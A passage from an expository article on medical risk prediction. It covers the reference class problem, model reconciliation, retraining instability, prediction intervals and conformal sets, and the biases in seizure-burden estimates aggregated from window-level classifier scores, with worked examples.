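If the woman's blood test is normal, a model that uses only the blood test gives her a risk of 6%, and a model that uses both facts gives her 10%. Four calibrated models have now given her four different risks: 12%, 20%, 6% and 10%. A doctor who knows both facts should prefer the 10%, because it is based on all the information used for the other three. But another test might split her group of 250 again, and there is no particular reason to expect the estimate to stop changing.

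### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the reference class problem: the data don't show which of a patient's many reference classes gives the patient's own risk.

Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, asks what it could mean to speak of "the risk" that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. An insurer might match Sam with people of the same age, sex, smoking habits, diet and physical activity, and calculate their death rate. That rate depends on which characteristics the insurer chose, and it leaves out whatever else the insurer knows about Sam. Adding characteristics shrinks the group until only Sam is left. The death rate is then either 0% or 100%, and nobody knows which until the year is over.

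Dawid also gives the medical example of the actress Angelina Jolie, who wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87% because she carried a faulty BRCA1 gene. She added that the risk is different for each woman. Dawid traces the figure to the website of Myriad Genetics, a testing company, which gave a risk of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. The figure Jolie was given as her personal risk was apparently the top of a range for a broad group.

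Dawid then tries the opposite approach, starting with a probability for each individual and testing the whole set against what happens. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always gives 50% is calibrated, and so is one who correctly alternates between 0% and 100%. But the first forecaster fails a check of the odd-numbered days alone, because it rains on either all of them or none. Suppose two forecasters use the same information, and both are calibrated on every subset of days that anyone could pick out with that information. Dawid shows that their forecasts must eventually agree.

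This comes close to defining an individual's risk but falls short. The agreement holds only in the long run, so one could change the forecast for any single patient and still pass. No forecasting method can guarantee in advance that it will pass. The forecasts are also correct only relative to the information used. For the woman with a family history, the right forecast is 20% before the blood test result arrives and 30% or 10% afterwards, depending on the result.

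### Making two models agree

If two models disagree about many patients, the data can at least show that one of them is wrong. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) describes a procedure that finds a large group of people about whom the models disagree in the same direction, measures the event rate in that group, corrects the model that is further off, and then repeats the search.

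We can apply it to the model that uses only family history (20% or 4%) and the one that uses only the blood test (18% or 6%), counting any gap above 5 percentage points as a disagreement.

- For people with a family history and a normal blood test, the models predict 20% and 6%, and the true rate is 10%. The procedure lowers the family-history model's prediction to 10%.
- For people with no family history and an abnormal blood test, they predict 4% and 18%, and the true rate is 6%. The procedure lowers the blood-test model's prediction to 6%.

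The two models are now within 4 points of each other for everyone. As with multicalibration, each correction is an improvement (here in the Brier score), so the process always ends. If ε is the gap that counts as a disagreement and α is the smallest share of people worth arguing about, then

number of corrections ≤ 16 × (sum of the two Brier scores) ÷ (α × ε²)

With ε at 0.05 and α at 0.1, the formula allows about 13,000 corrections in this example, where two are enough.

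People with both a family history and an abnormal blood test still get 20% from one model and 18% from the other, although 30% of them have the disease. The procedure never examines them, because the models agree. Roth and colleagues are open about this and promise agreement, not truth. (A new calibration check would catch the error, since everyone who still gets 20% belongs to this group.)

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, made the first working version and ran it on five non-medical datasets about subjects such as crime, income and credit. The models' predictions quickly became almost identical.

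Two models that agree about 99% of people still disagree about the other 1%. Roth and colleagues call one such person Kasey and ask why he should be satisfied. They answer that people like him are rare enough for an institution to send their cases to a panel of experts, or to use whichever prediction favours them. The panel would suit a hospital, but choosing the favourable prediction often wouldn't, because a patient considering preventive surgery can be harmed by a prediction that is either too low or too high.

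### Does a patient have a risk of her own?

Dawid, like Barreñada and colleagues, holds that objective individual risks don't exist. If they are right, a clinician can report only what happens to groups: "Of 100 women whose mammograms look like yours, about three develop breast cancer within five years." Adding "so your own risk is 3%" would be at best a figure of speech.

On a milder view, a clinician can speak of a group's frequency as one patient's risk, as long as they name the group. Dawid uses the term "individualized risk" for a group frequency that is relevant to one of the group's members. A clinician could then say, "Going by your mammogram alone, your risk is about 3%."

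The device description in FDA's summary of Allix5, which Innolitics reproduces, calls the output a "population-based risk estimate" of the proportion who will get breast cancer among women with similar mammogram features. Yet the indications for use in the same document describe it as the probability "that the individual will receive a diagnosis". A woman who read only the indications could reasonably think the software had worked out her personal risk.

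Also, neither a patient nor her doctor can tell which women make up the group behind her Allix5 score, because a neural network determines which mammograms count as similar. With an older risk calculator, she can see that the group consists of, say, 60-year-old smokers with high blood pressure. The Allix5 estimate also leaves out the chance that she will die of something else first.

Others treat individual risk as real but unknown. Much of the machine learning literature assumes that each person has a true probability, which the model is meant to approximate. A clinician who holds this view could say: "Your own risk may be well above or below 3%. We can't measure it, and this is our best estimate." This statement is suitably modest, but no study of outcomes could confirm that the hidden number exists. If 20 of 100 patients fall ill, each may have had a 20% risk, or 20 may have been certain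 to fall ill and 80 certain not to. Roth and colleagues make the same point about rainy days. The "true" probability in these papers is also usually a rate for a group. Behzad and colleagues, for example, define it as the probability of the event given a person's recorded features, which is the rate among everyone with the same record.

Dawid tentatively prefers personal probability, the odds at which a well-informed person would bet. A doctor might say, "Knowing everything I know about you, I'd put it at about 5%." Nobody can check that single statement, but others can compare many of the doctor's forecasts with what happened. Dawid warns that professionals are often far more confident in such judgements than their record justifies.

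*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) criticises writers on algorithmic fairness for inferring how confident one should be about an individual from a fact about groups. Adding the words "on average" would not correct this mistake. A doctor may know that a group's 20% rate is an average and still be wrong to adopt 20% as her own degree of belief about a patient, for instance if she has just seen a normal blood test.

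"Going by your mammogram alone" is probably the best wording for a percentage that software prints. It is short, researchers can check it in a study, and it allows for whatever else the doctor knows.

### Would a retrained model give the same number?

Even if everyone agreed on the reference class, the 20% might be partly an accident of how the developers built the model.

A patient's predicted risk depends partly on which patients happened to be in the training data. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, measured this effect by bootstrapping, which means rebuilding the model hundreds of times, each time on a new sample drawn at random from the original patients, with repeats allowed. They used GUSTO-I, a trial of treatments for heart attack, to predict death within 30 days from eight facts about each patient. With all 40,830 patients,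 the rebuilt models gave a person with a predicted risk of 20% a risk of between about 15% and 25%. With a random 500 patients, of whom 35 died, the range was about 0% to 80%. The AUC did not reveal this instability, since it was 0.82 for the small model and 0.80 for the large one.

Neural networks add a second source of random variation, because training starts from random weights and takes the patients in random order. A number called the seed fixes both. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, separated the effect of the seed from the effect of which patients were sampled. They trained each model 100 times, either on new samples of patients or on the same patients with a new seed, and applied every version to the same 10,000 test patients. They used both GUSTO-I and simulated patients whose true risks they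 knew.

Their *flip rate* is the share of pairs of retrained models that disagree about whether a patient's risk is above the decision threshold. It can't go much above 50%. The table gives their results for simulated patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%, just below the threshold of about 53%. The spread is the width of the range containing the middle 95% of a patient's predictions.

| Training patients | What changed | Spread, logistic regression | Spread, neural network | Flip rate, logistic regression | Flip rate, neural network |
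|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | The patients | 26 points | 49 points | 30% | 40% |
| 5,000 | The patients | 8 points | 15 points | 10% | 16% |
| 500 | Only the seed | 0 | 14 points | 0% | 6% |
| 5,000 | Only the seed | 0 | 9 points | 0% | 7% |

With new samples of 5,000 patients, all the models were right about 74% of the time, so a developer would have had no reason to choose between them on accuracy. Miller and Blume describe the effect of the seed as comparable to that of new training data, but in their figures it is smaller. The spread from changing the seed was a little over a quarter as wide as the spread from new training data with 500 patients, and about 60% as wide with 5,000. But increasing the sample from 500 to 5,000 patients barely changed the flip rate that the seed alone produced.

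Conflicting recommendations were rare for patients whose risk was far from the threshold. With 5,000 training patients, practically nobody with a true risk below 40% or above 60% got them. In GUSTO-I, where about 7% of patients died and the threshold was also about 7%, the networks' predictions again varied more than those of logistic regression. Much of the variation was among high-risk patients, whom nearly every version would have put above 7% anyway.

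Developers also make choices that other competent developers would make differently. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, all with the same six predictors. They varied the type of model, the definition of tumour size, the treatment of missing values, the hospital that supplied the data (in Leuven, Rome or Malmö) and the random sample. They then applied every model to the same 100 women.

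When only the sample varied, the average spread in a woman's predictions fell from 22 percentage points with 400 training patients to 4 points with 10,000. When everything varied, the average spread fell only from 46 points to 39, and one woman's predictions covered nearly the whole scale. Even with 10,000 training patients, an average of 11% of the models led to a different decision from the majority at the usual 10% threshold for specialised surgery.

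Some of the disagreement in those figures is between good models and bad ones. The average AUC was 0.93, but using a few of the models would lead to worse decisions than using no model. The larger training sets were also synthetic. However, Barreñada and colleagues used the same six predictors throughout, so the figures leave out any disagreement caused by the choice of predictors, which matters most to the reference class problem.

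A comparison of five methods for diagnosing a blood clot in the leg has a similar weakness. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, applied each method to the same six facts about 6,087 patients and got AUCs between 0.81 and 0.84. But one patient's risk was 1.1% by ordinary logistic regression, 2.8% by a variant called ridge regression, 1.2% by a neural network, 10% by a support vector machine and 0% by a random forest. The threshold for further tests was 2%, so two of the five estimates were above it and three were below.

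The support vector machine and the random forest were badly calibrated, so their numbers are weak evidence. Yusufujiang and colleagues describe the neural network as well calibrated, but it appears poorly calibrated near the threshold in their table. About 5% of the patients with a predicted risk below 2% had a clot. This is an ordinary calibration error that could have been found by checking the low predictions more closely.

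Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, studied QRISK2, which British doctors use to decide who should be offered a statin. They rebuilt it using the records of about 3.9 million patients and added information in stages, such as anxiety, alcohol abuse, region and calendar year. Women whose ten-year risk was between 9% and 10% in the original version had risks from 4.4% to 16.3% in the final one, and the range for men was 4.6% to 15.8%. The usual measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk barely changed, rising from 0.86 to 0.87 in women and from 0.84 to 0.85 in men.

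Pate and colleagues estimated that the original version put 6.7 million people in England above the 10% threshold for a statin, and that the final version would move 3.8 million of them below it. Most of this drop reflects a decline in heart disease of about 4% a year, rather than the choice of reference class. A model that ignores the decline gives today's patients risks that are too high. The spread among people with the same original score is better evidence of how much a risk depends on what the developers decided to include. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data* reports a similar effect for the newer QRISK3, whose predictions for individual patients changed substantially once the researchers allowed for differences between general practices.

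### What an interval covers

A calculator can print a range next to the risk, as CRASH does for patients with head injuries. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 54-year-old whose estimated risk of death or severe disability within six months is 59%, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%.

The interval concerns the average risk of people with this patient's recorded characteristics, and reflects the limited number of patients in the training data. It doesn't describe the patient's own outcome, which will be either good or bad. Dawid discusses researchers who missed this distinction. For a card game that a player wins 75% of the time, they calculated a 95% interval of 12% to 99% for a single deal. But with a fair deck the 75% is certain. The only uncertainty is which card comes up, and an interval can't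 express that.

The usual interval also leaves out the uncertainty that comes from developers' choices, such as what information the model uses. For women with a QRISK2 risk between 9% and 10%, the average 95% interval ran from 9.1% to 9.9%, but adding information to the model moved their risks to anywhere between 4.4% and 16.3%. A narrow interval shows that the training data were plentiful, but another good model could still give the same patient a different risk.

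Steyerberg (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Patient-level Predictions*, recommends expressing the same uncertainty more intuitively as an *effective sample size*, the number of patients exactly like this one whom researchers would have to follow to estimate the risk equally well. For a risk p with standard error SE, it is roughly p(1 − p)/SE². The CRASH interval corresponds to about 80 patients. Flexible methods such as neural networks and random forests tend to have low effective sample sizes. Barreñada and colleagues suggest that a model might give no prediction if the number is below 10. This minimum is lenient because one case in ten patients is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

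Researchers who test a finished model can also take an interval from its calibration curve. In one model for the return of breast cancer, the 95% interval for women with a predicted risk of 80% ran from 78% to 100%. For women with a predicted risk of 20%, it ran from about 25% to 45%, which excludes the predicted 20%. These intervals can reveal miscalibration, which intervals from the training data can't, but they are the same for everyone with the same prediction.

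*Conformal prediction*, which Riley and colleagues mention as a newer approach, offers a different kind of guarantee. It gives each patient a set of possible answers, and the set contains the right answer for at least a chosen share of patients, provided that new patients resemble those used to set it up. The family-history model shows how it works. The software takes past patients and looks up the probability that the model had given to what turned out to be true:

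- 96% for the 480 healthy people without a family history
- 80% for the 400 healthy people with one
- 20% for the 100 ill people with one
- 4% for the 20 ill people without one

To be right for 95% of people, the software has to include every answer with a probability of at least 20%. People with a family history then get the set "ill or healthy", and everyone else gets "healthy". The sets are right for 98% of people, which meets the target. But a woman with a family history learns nothing from her set, and all 20 ill people without a family history get the wrong answer. If the target were 85%, everyone would get "healthy", which would be right for 88% of people but wrong for everyone who is ill.

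More elaborate versions can guarantee a success rate separately for ill and healthy people, or for named groups, but none can usefully guarantee one for an individual patient without further assumptions. The sets also don't contain the patient's risk, because past records show who fell ill, not what each person's risk was.

People disagree about whether patients should see how uncertain a prediction is. Riley and colleagues, in a 2025 article, want every model to come with a measure of uncertainty, but they don't want doctors to show it to every patient. A contributor from a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer, recalled being told of a "70% chance of survival" and wrote that an interval might have led to different treatment. An international group that sets standards for decision aids urges caution, because uncertainty can be upsetting and hard to understand.

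### When a group's frequency is enough

Barreñada and colleagues argue that a prediction model is worth using if it improves decisions across the population, even if an equally useful model would lead to different advice for some patients. Steyerberg likewise holds that decisions are better with individualised estimates than without them.

Suppose doctors treat anyone with a risk above 15% among the 1,000 people with and without a family history. Using the family-history model, they treat 500 people, whose average risk is 20%. Using the blood-test model, they treat a partly different 500, whose average risk is 18%. By this argument, either policy is better than treating everyone or no one. But the two models lead to opposite decisions for half the population. That half consists of two groups with true rates of 10% and 6%, so doctors using a model that included both family history and the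 blood test would treat none of them.

So a calibrated frequency is enough to justify a policy, such as inviting all women above a certain risk for an extra scan. It is also enough for a decision about one patient if nothing else the doctor knows, or could easily find out, is likely to move the patient's risk across the threshold. Even a very unstable prediction can be good enough, as Riley and colleagues (2023) point out, because a range from 30% to 100% may not matter if treatment starts at 5% or 10%.

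When a patient's risk is close to the threshold, small technical choices can change the advice. Riley and colleagues' 2025 article describes a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The model's equation gives him a risk of 5.1%. Averaging over all the plausible versions of the equation gives 4.7%, which is the better estimate for a decision and falls below his threshold. Because both estimates are so close to 5%, neither choice is clearly wrong, and his own feelings about a biopsy are a better guide than the small difference between them.

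A group's frequency isn't enough when the doctor knows something important that wasn't in the model's input. If Allix5 gives 3% to a woman who carries a BRCA1 mutation, her doctor should not plan her care around the 3%. The published rates for carriers are a much better starting point, although they don't take her mammogram into account. The ideal figure would be the cancer rate among carriers with mammograms like hers, but there may be too few such women for anyone to have measured it.

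## Why adding up window outputs gives a biased event burden

An event burden, such as the share of time a patient spends in seizure, can be right for a group and wrong for one of its members, even though it involves no future risk. Even if a monitor's window scores are perfectly calibrated over all patients together, the burden calculated from them for one patient is usually wrong, and in a predictable direction.

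There are two usual ways to estimate the burden. The *flagged share* is the share of windows that score above a cut-off, and the *mean probability* is the average of all the window scores. Machine-learning researchers call this task *quantification*, which means estimating how common something is in a collection without necessarily classifying each item correctly.

### Counting windows above a cut-off

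Let B be a patient's true burden. The software flags some of the windows that contain an event, in proportion to its sensitivity, and some of the windows that don't, in proportion to its false-positive rate (1 − specificity). On average, therefore,

flagged share = B × sensitivity + (1 − B) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the software classifies ten-second windows with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. A day has 8,640 windows. If a patient is in seizure 1% of the time, about 86 windows contain a seizure, and the software flags 78 of them. It also flags 171 of the 8,554 windows without one. The estimated burden is therefore 249 out of 8,640 windows, or 2.9%, nearly three times the true burden. For a patient in seizure half the time, the software misses 432 seizure windows and wrongly flags only 86 others, so it estimates the burden at 46% instead of 50%.

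The two errors cancel only when there are as many missed windows as false ones, which here happens at a burden of 0.02/(0.10 + 0.02), or 16.7%. Below that the reading is too high, and above it too low. Changing the cut-off moves this point but doesn't remove the bias. *All Thresholds Barred* (Navine, Denton and colleagues, 2024), which counts bird calls in five-second windows of forest recordings, shows that the best cut-off depends on the true share of windows with a call, which is the quantity being measured. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (Tasche, 2016) found that training a classifier specifically to give the right count without correction can work only if the true share is the same, or nearly the same, as in the training data.

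The bias distorts low burdens most, and doctors often act on low burdens. According to *Questions and Controversies in Neonatal Seizures*, one drug trial required a burden of 30 seconds an hour before treating a newborn, and some physicians start treatment at two minutes an hour. With a specificity of 0.98, adding up window outputs would give a baby with no seizures a burden of 72 seconds an hour. Keeping that false burden under 30 seconds an hour would require a specificity above 0.992.

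A specificity of 0.999 still gives about nine false-positive windows a day. These add little to the estimated burden, under four seconds an hour, but they matter much more if the software reports whether the patient had any seizure that day.

Burdens given as events per day have a similar bias, because false detections add to the count. The trial protocol *Real world testing and cost‐effectiveness analysis of subcutaneous EEG (REAL‐ASE)* reports a mean sensitivity of 89% and 5.5 false detections a day for its seizure software. On those figures, a person with one seizure a day would average 6.4 detections a day, compared with 5.5 for a person with no seizures. Technicians in the trial therefore remove suspected false detections before a doctor sees the data.

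### Averaging the window probabilities

Averaging the scores avoids the cut-off, so it keeps the difference between a score of 51% and one of 99%. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves that the average is exactly right if the scores are calibrated on the same set of items being averaged. But developers usually calibrate on windows pooled from many patients and then average over a single patient's windows.

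Suppose a developer pools 3,500 windows, 10% of which contain a seizure, and the software gives only two scores.

| Score | Windows with a seizure | Windows without | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| 2.5% | 80 | 3,120 | 3,200 |
| All | 350 | 3,150 | 3,500 |

Both scores are perfectly calibrated, since 270 of 300 is 90% and 80 of 3,200 is 2.5%. The average score is 70% for windows with a seizure and 3.3% for windows without. A patient who has no seizures therefore has a mean probability of 3.3%, and one who is in seizure half the time has a mean of 36.7%, the midpoint of 70% and 3.3%.

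In general, let P be the prevalence in the pooled windows and s the gap between the two average scores, here 0.70 − 0.033 = 0.667. Statisticians call this gap the discrimination slope. Calibration makes the average over the whole pool equal P, and each percentage point of burden above or below P moves a patient's average by s points, so on average

mean probability = P + s × (B − P)

The formula pulls every patient's estimate towards the pooled average. Only perfect software has an s of 1, and with an s of 0 every patient's estimate would be 10%. The next table gives the results of both methods for several true burdens. Its columns describe two different invented programs, so comparing them doesn't show which method is better.

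| True burden | Flagged share (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.98) | Mean probability (P = 10%, s = 0.667) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 10.0% |
| 16.7% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| 50% | 46.0% | 36.7% |
| 90% | 81.2% | 63.3% |

If a hospital's patients resemble the pool, the sum of their mean probabilities is correct because the individual errors cancel. Comparisons between patients, or before and after treatment, are still biased. A drug that cuts a patient's burden from 20% to 10% would appear to cut it from 16.7% to 10%, a 40% reduction instead of the true 50%.

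The bias arises because windows with the same score have different probabilities of containing a seizure in different patients. In a patient without seizures, none of the windows scored 90% contain a seizure. In a patient who is in seizure half the time, about 99% of those windows do, as do 19% of the windows scored 2.5%. This is the same class-mix problem as in model training, with each patient as a separate population. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) describes the same effect for groups of people, where a score calibrated to one prevalence becomes miscalibrated by different amounts when prevalence changes by different amounts across groups.

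In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) measured how much classifier quality matters. They calibrated two simulated classifiers on data with 20% positives and applied them to data with 60%. The average calibrated score was 52.6% for the strong classifier but only 23.9% for the weak one, so a doctor relying on the weak one would miss most of the increase in burden.

### When one patient's windows differ from another's

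Both formulas assume that patients differ only in how many seizure and non-seizure windows they have. Within each type of window, high scores must be equally common in every patient.

False detection rates also vary between patients. In *Wearable Reduced-Channel EEG System for Remote Seizure Monitoring*, the software made 99 false detections in 93 hours of one patient's recording, or 1.07 an hour. No other patient had more than 0.17 an hour. If a patient's ordinary brain waves or chewing habits lower the specificity from 0.98 to 0.90, the measured seizure burden is 10% even when the patient has no seizures, which is enough to reach the lowest notification level on Ceribell's monitor.

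Sensitivity may vary with the burden. In the trial *A machine-learning algorithm for neonatal seizure recognition*, the share of seizure hours identified rose with the seizure burden within the hour, both with and without the algorithm's help. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an hour with more seizure activity offers more chances to notice some of it. But if brief or faint seizures are harder to detect window by window, the algorithm will miss a larger share of seizure windows at low burdens than the formula predicts, and these misses will partly offset the false positives.

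Bird recordings provide a rare direct test, because Navine and colleagues knew the true share of windows with calls at each of five sites in Hawaii. They compared two methods for a small songbird, the Hawaiʻi ʻamakihi. One applied a calibration from all sites pooled. The other assumed that windows with calls had one score distribution at every site and windows without calls had another, and fitted the mixture of the two that best matched each site's scores.

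| Site | True share | Pooled calibration | Best-matching mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puʻu Lāʻau | 74.8% | 64.0% | 99.1% |
| Hakalau | 24.1% | 20.2% | 3.9% |
| Mauna Kea | 0% | 26.3% | 0% |
| Mauna Loa | 0% | 20.5% | 0% |
| Hāmākua | 0% | 12.3% | 0% |

Pooled calibration gave nonzero estimates at three sites that had no birds, as the formula for the mean probability predicts. The mixture method was correct at the empty sites, but its estimate was far too high at Puʻu Lāʻau, where there was less background noise and calls scored higher than elsewhere. It did even worse with a petrel that nests on windy mountain tops. The classifier had apparently learned to associate wind with the bird, and at one site the estimate was 97% when the true figure was 19%. In a hospital, a ventilator or an electrode coming loose might mislead a classifier in the same way.

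Sometimes the opposite assumption is right, and a given score means the same thing in every patient. In Wu and Resnick's simulation of that case with a weak classifier, averaging the calibrated scores gave 33.3%, almost exactly the true value, while the mixture method gave 98%. They suggest using the direction of causation to choose between the assumptions. The score distributions should be stable if the condition produces the signal, as a seizure produces an EEG pattern, but the meaning of each score may be stable if the signal determines the label.

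For seizures, both assumptions are defensible. The seizure causes the brain waves, but the reference label is an expert's reading of those waves, and an expert may give an ambiguous ten seconds the same label whichever patient they came from. In practice, experts also look at the rest of the recording, so the truth probably lies between the two assumptions. The choice matters less when the classifier is stronger. With Wu and Resnick's strong classifier, the wrong assumption caused an error of 7 percentage points or less.

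### Overlapping windows, runs of errors and smoothing

Overlapping windows barely change the average, because apart from the two ends of the recording every moment counts equally often. They do inflate the apparent amount of data. Lemoine, Toffa and colleagues (2025), in *Improving diagnostic accuracy of routine EEG for epilepsy using deep learning*, used windows of 10 or 30 seconds with 95% overlap. A 20-minute recording then yields 781 windows of 30 seconds, although only 40 fit into it side by side. (They used the median window score to diagnose epilepsy, which a patient has or doesn't have throughout the recording. As an estimate of burden, a median would be a poor choice, because it can stay near zero until events fill half the windows.)

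The rule for labelling a window can also bias the total. If any seizure activity makes a window positive, a 20-second seizure touches three ten-second windows on average and so counts as 30 seconds. Counting only windows that are more than half seizure removes this error for seizures longer than a window.

Errors in neighbouring windows tend to occur together, since a nurse adjusting an electrode may disturb the signal for a minute or two. In an hour without seizures, at a specificity of 0.98, the 360 windows will usually include 2 to 13 false positives if errors are independent, giving an estimated burden of 0.6% to 3.6%. If errors come in runs of ten, 48% of such hours have no false positives and 16% have at least 20, giving an estimate of 5.6% or more. The long-run average is 2% in both cases, but clustering makes the estimate from a single hour much less reliable.

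Software that treats the windows as independent will report far too narrow an interval. For a day of the seizure-free patient's windows, with a mean probability of 3.3%, it gives a 95% interval of about 3.0% to 3.7%, although the true burden is zero. More windows would narrow the interval without bringing it closer to zero. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to carry a classifier's probabilities into a further measurement.

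Accuracy studies have the same problem, because a million windows from ten patients provide little information about how specificity varies between people. In *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio*, Kafentzis and Selisios (2026) used 9,772 coughs from 1,105 people. They put all of a person's coughs in either the training or the test data, and combined them into one probability per person before calculating the uncertainty. Splitting the data cough by cough can inflate results, because the model may recognise the person or the microphone.

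Many programs smooth the scores, for example by averaging each window with its neighbours before applying the cut-off. This removes isolated false positives, but it also removes short seizures and does little against long runs of errors. Researchers therefore need to measure sensitivity and specificity again after smoothing. Averaging neighbouring scores barely changes the mean probability across all windows, so its bias remains.

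### Discarded windows

Devices often discard windows that are too noisy to classify. If seizures make patients move, the software will discard a larger share of seizure windows than of other windows. Suppose a patient is in seizure 5% of the time, and the software discards half of the seizure windows and a fifth of the rest but classifies the remaining windows perfectly. The burden among the remaining windows is 3.2%. If the software counts the discarded windows as seizure-free, the burden is 2.5%.

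Keeping noisy windows doesn't fully solve the problem either, because noise can hide events as well as imitate them. *Quantitative artifact reduction and pharmacologic paralysis improve detection of EEG epileptiform activity* found that drugs that paralyse the muscles made epileptiform activity easier to detect in critically ill patients.

Statisticians can partly correct for missing data by giving more weight to the remaining windows that most resemble the discarded ones. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, used this method to account for people who had refused an HIV test, based on four characteristics, including age and education. For windows, the characteristics could be the time of day or whether the patient was asleep. The method works only if discarded windows contain seizures as often as remaining windows with the same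 characteristics. That is doubtful when the seizure itself causes the noise. A display could at least show what share of the recording the software left out.

### The worst hour

Doctors often care more about the worst period than the average. In newborns with a suspected lack of oxygen at birth, *Relationship of Neonatal Seizure Burden Before Treatment and Response* found that the first drug was less likely to work when the burden in the worst hour was higher, but total seizure duration did not predict this. The study recommends that EEG software report the worst hour. For patients with acute brain injury, *How many patients do you need?* uses the burden in the worst six hours, calculated from two-second segments. Alsherbini and colleagues took the highest five-minute burden in each recording and treated 90% or more as a sign of status epilepticus.

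The highest of many noisy readings is too high on average, even when there are good medical reasons to use it. If a patient has no seizures and the model's specificity is 0.98, the measured burden averages 2% for a single hour, but the highest of 24 hourly readings averages 3.6% if the errors are independent and 7.5% if they come in runs of ten. Longer recordings raise the maximum further, so a patient monitored for three days will tend to look worse than an identical patient monitored for one. Sliding periods also raise it because they allow more starting points.

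False positives inflate the maximum most easily when the periods are short. Ten false-positive windows in a row are enough to raise a five-minute period's reading to 33%, and that stays the maximum however low the other readings are that day. Adjusting the maximum by the average bias doesn't correct it, since the worst hour ranks highest partly because its errors were unusually large. A fair comparison needs recordings of equal length and someone to review the worst hour.

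### The chance of any event

Software can also combine window outputs into the probability that at least one event occurred. A simple formula, which assumes that the windows are independent, multiplies the chances that each window is free of events and subtracts the result from 1. If all 360 windows in an hour have a calibrated probability of 1%, this gives 1 − 0.99³⁶⁰, or about 97%.

The answer is far too high because it treats the windows as independent. A three-minute seizure fills 18 consecutive windows, so an average burden of 1% corresponds to only about one seizure in five hours. The chance of seeing one in a given hour is then about 19%. It could be as low as 1% if the uncertainty is about whether a single pattern lasting the whole hour is a seizure. Without knowing how the windows depend on each other, we know only that the probability of a seizure during the hour is at least that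 of the highest-scoring window and at most the sum of all the windows' probabilities.

(Compounding a steady risk of 1% an hour to 21% a day is legitimate when each 1% is the chance of a first event in that hour, given none before. A window score is the chance that an event is present, including one that began earlier.)

Flagging a patient as soon as any window exceeds the cut-off has much the same effect. At a specificity of 0.999 and with independent errors, almost every seizure-free patient would have at least one false positive window a day. For 95% of them to have none in a day, the software could make only about six errors per million windows. If errors occur in runs, the effect is smaller because the same number of false positive windows falls on fewer days.

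### Inverting the formula

If the sensitivity and specificity are known, the formula for the flagged share can be solved for B:

B = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper on screening tests. In machine learning it is called adjusted count, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) traces the two-class version back to at least 1966. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, a reading of 2.88% becomes 0.0088/0.88, or 1%, and a reading of 46% becomes 50%.

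The equivalent correction for the mean probability is to subtract the average score of event-free windows and divide by s. In the example with two scores, this changes 3.3% to 0% and 36.7% to 50%.

Both corrections magnify chance errors. If the sensitivity and specificity are exact, the variance of the corrected burden is

reading × (1 − reading) ÷ (n × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²)

where n is the number of independent observations, which for correlated windows is much smaller than the number of windows. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.80, the divisor in the correction is 0.40, so every error in the reading becomes 2.5 times as large. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) describes versions that move the cut-off to make the correction more stable.

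Uncertainty about the specificity is often the bigger problem. Edwards and colleagues give the example of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3%) had a positive rapid test for HIV. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with values from zero to nearly 10%. About four fifths of the variance comes from the specificity, which an earlier study had estimated from only 32 women without HIV.

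Correcting a single patient's burden accurately requires that patient's own specificity. If a seizure-free patient's specificity is 0.97 but the correction uses 0.98, the corrected burden is 1.1%. If the patient's specificity is 0.99, the result is −1.1%. A negative result is a warning that the assumed accuracy may not apply. Replacing negative results with zero makes the average over seizure-free patients too high, because the positive errors remain.

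### Using all the scores

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) proposed a way to estimate a new prevalence without new labels. The method takes the mean probability as its first estimate of the patient's prevalence. It then adjusts every score to that prevalence with the odds correction used for rebalanced training data, averages the adjusted scores to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

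For the patient who is in seizure half the time, the estimate rises from 36.7% to 45.4%, 48.3% and 49.3%, and eventually reaches 50%. For the patient without seizures, it falls from 3.3% to 1.5%, 0.9% and 0.6%, and approaches zero. The method also produces adjusted scores for the individual windows, which was its original purpose.

*Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) shows that the method of Saerens and colleagues and adjusted count both recover the true prevalence, given unlimited data, when only prevalence changes. Neither recovers it if the patient's score distributions within seizure and non-seizure windows differ from the pool's. Suppose a patient has no seizures, but 5% of their windows score 90%, compared with the 1% expected from the pool. The Saerens method then estimates a burden of 5.3%, because it can fit the extra high scores only by raising the estimated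 burden.

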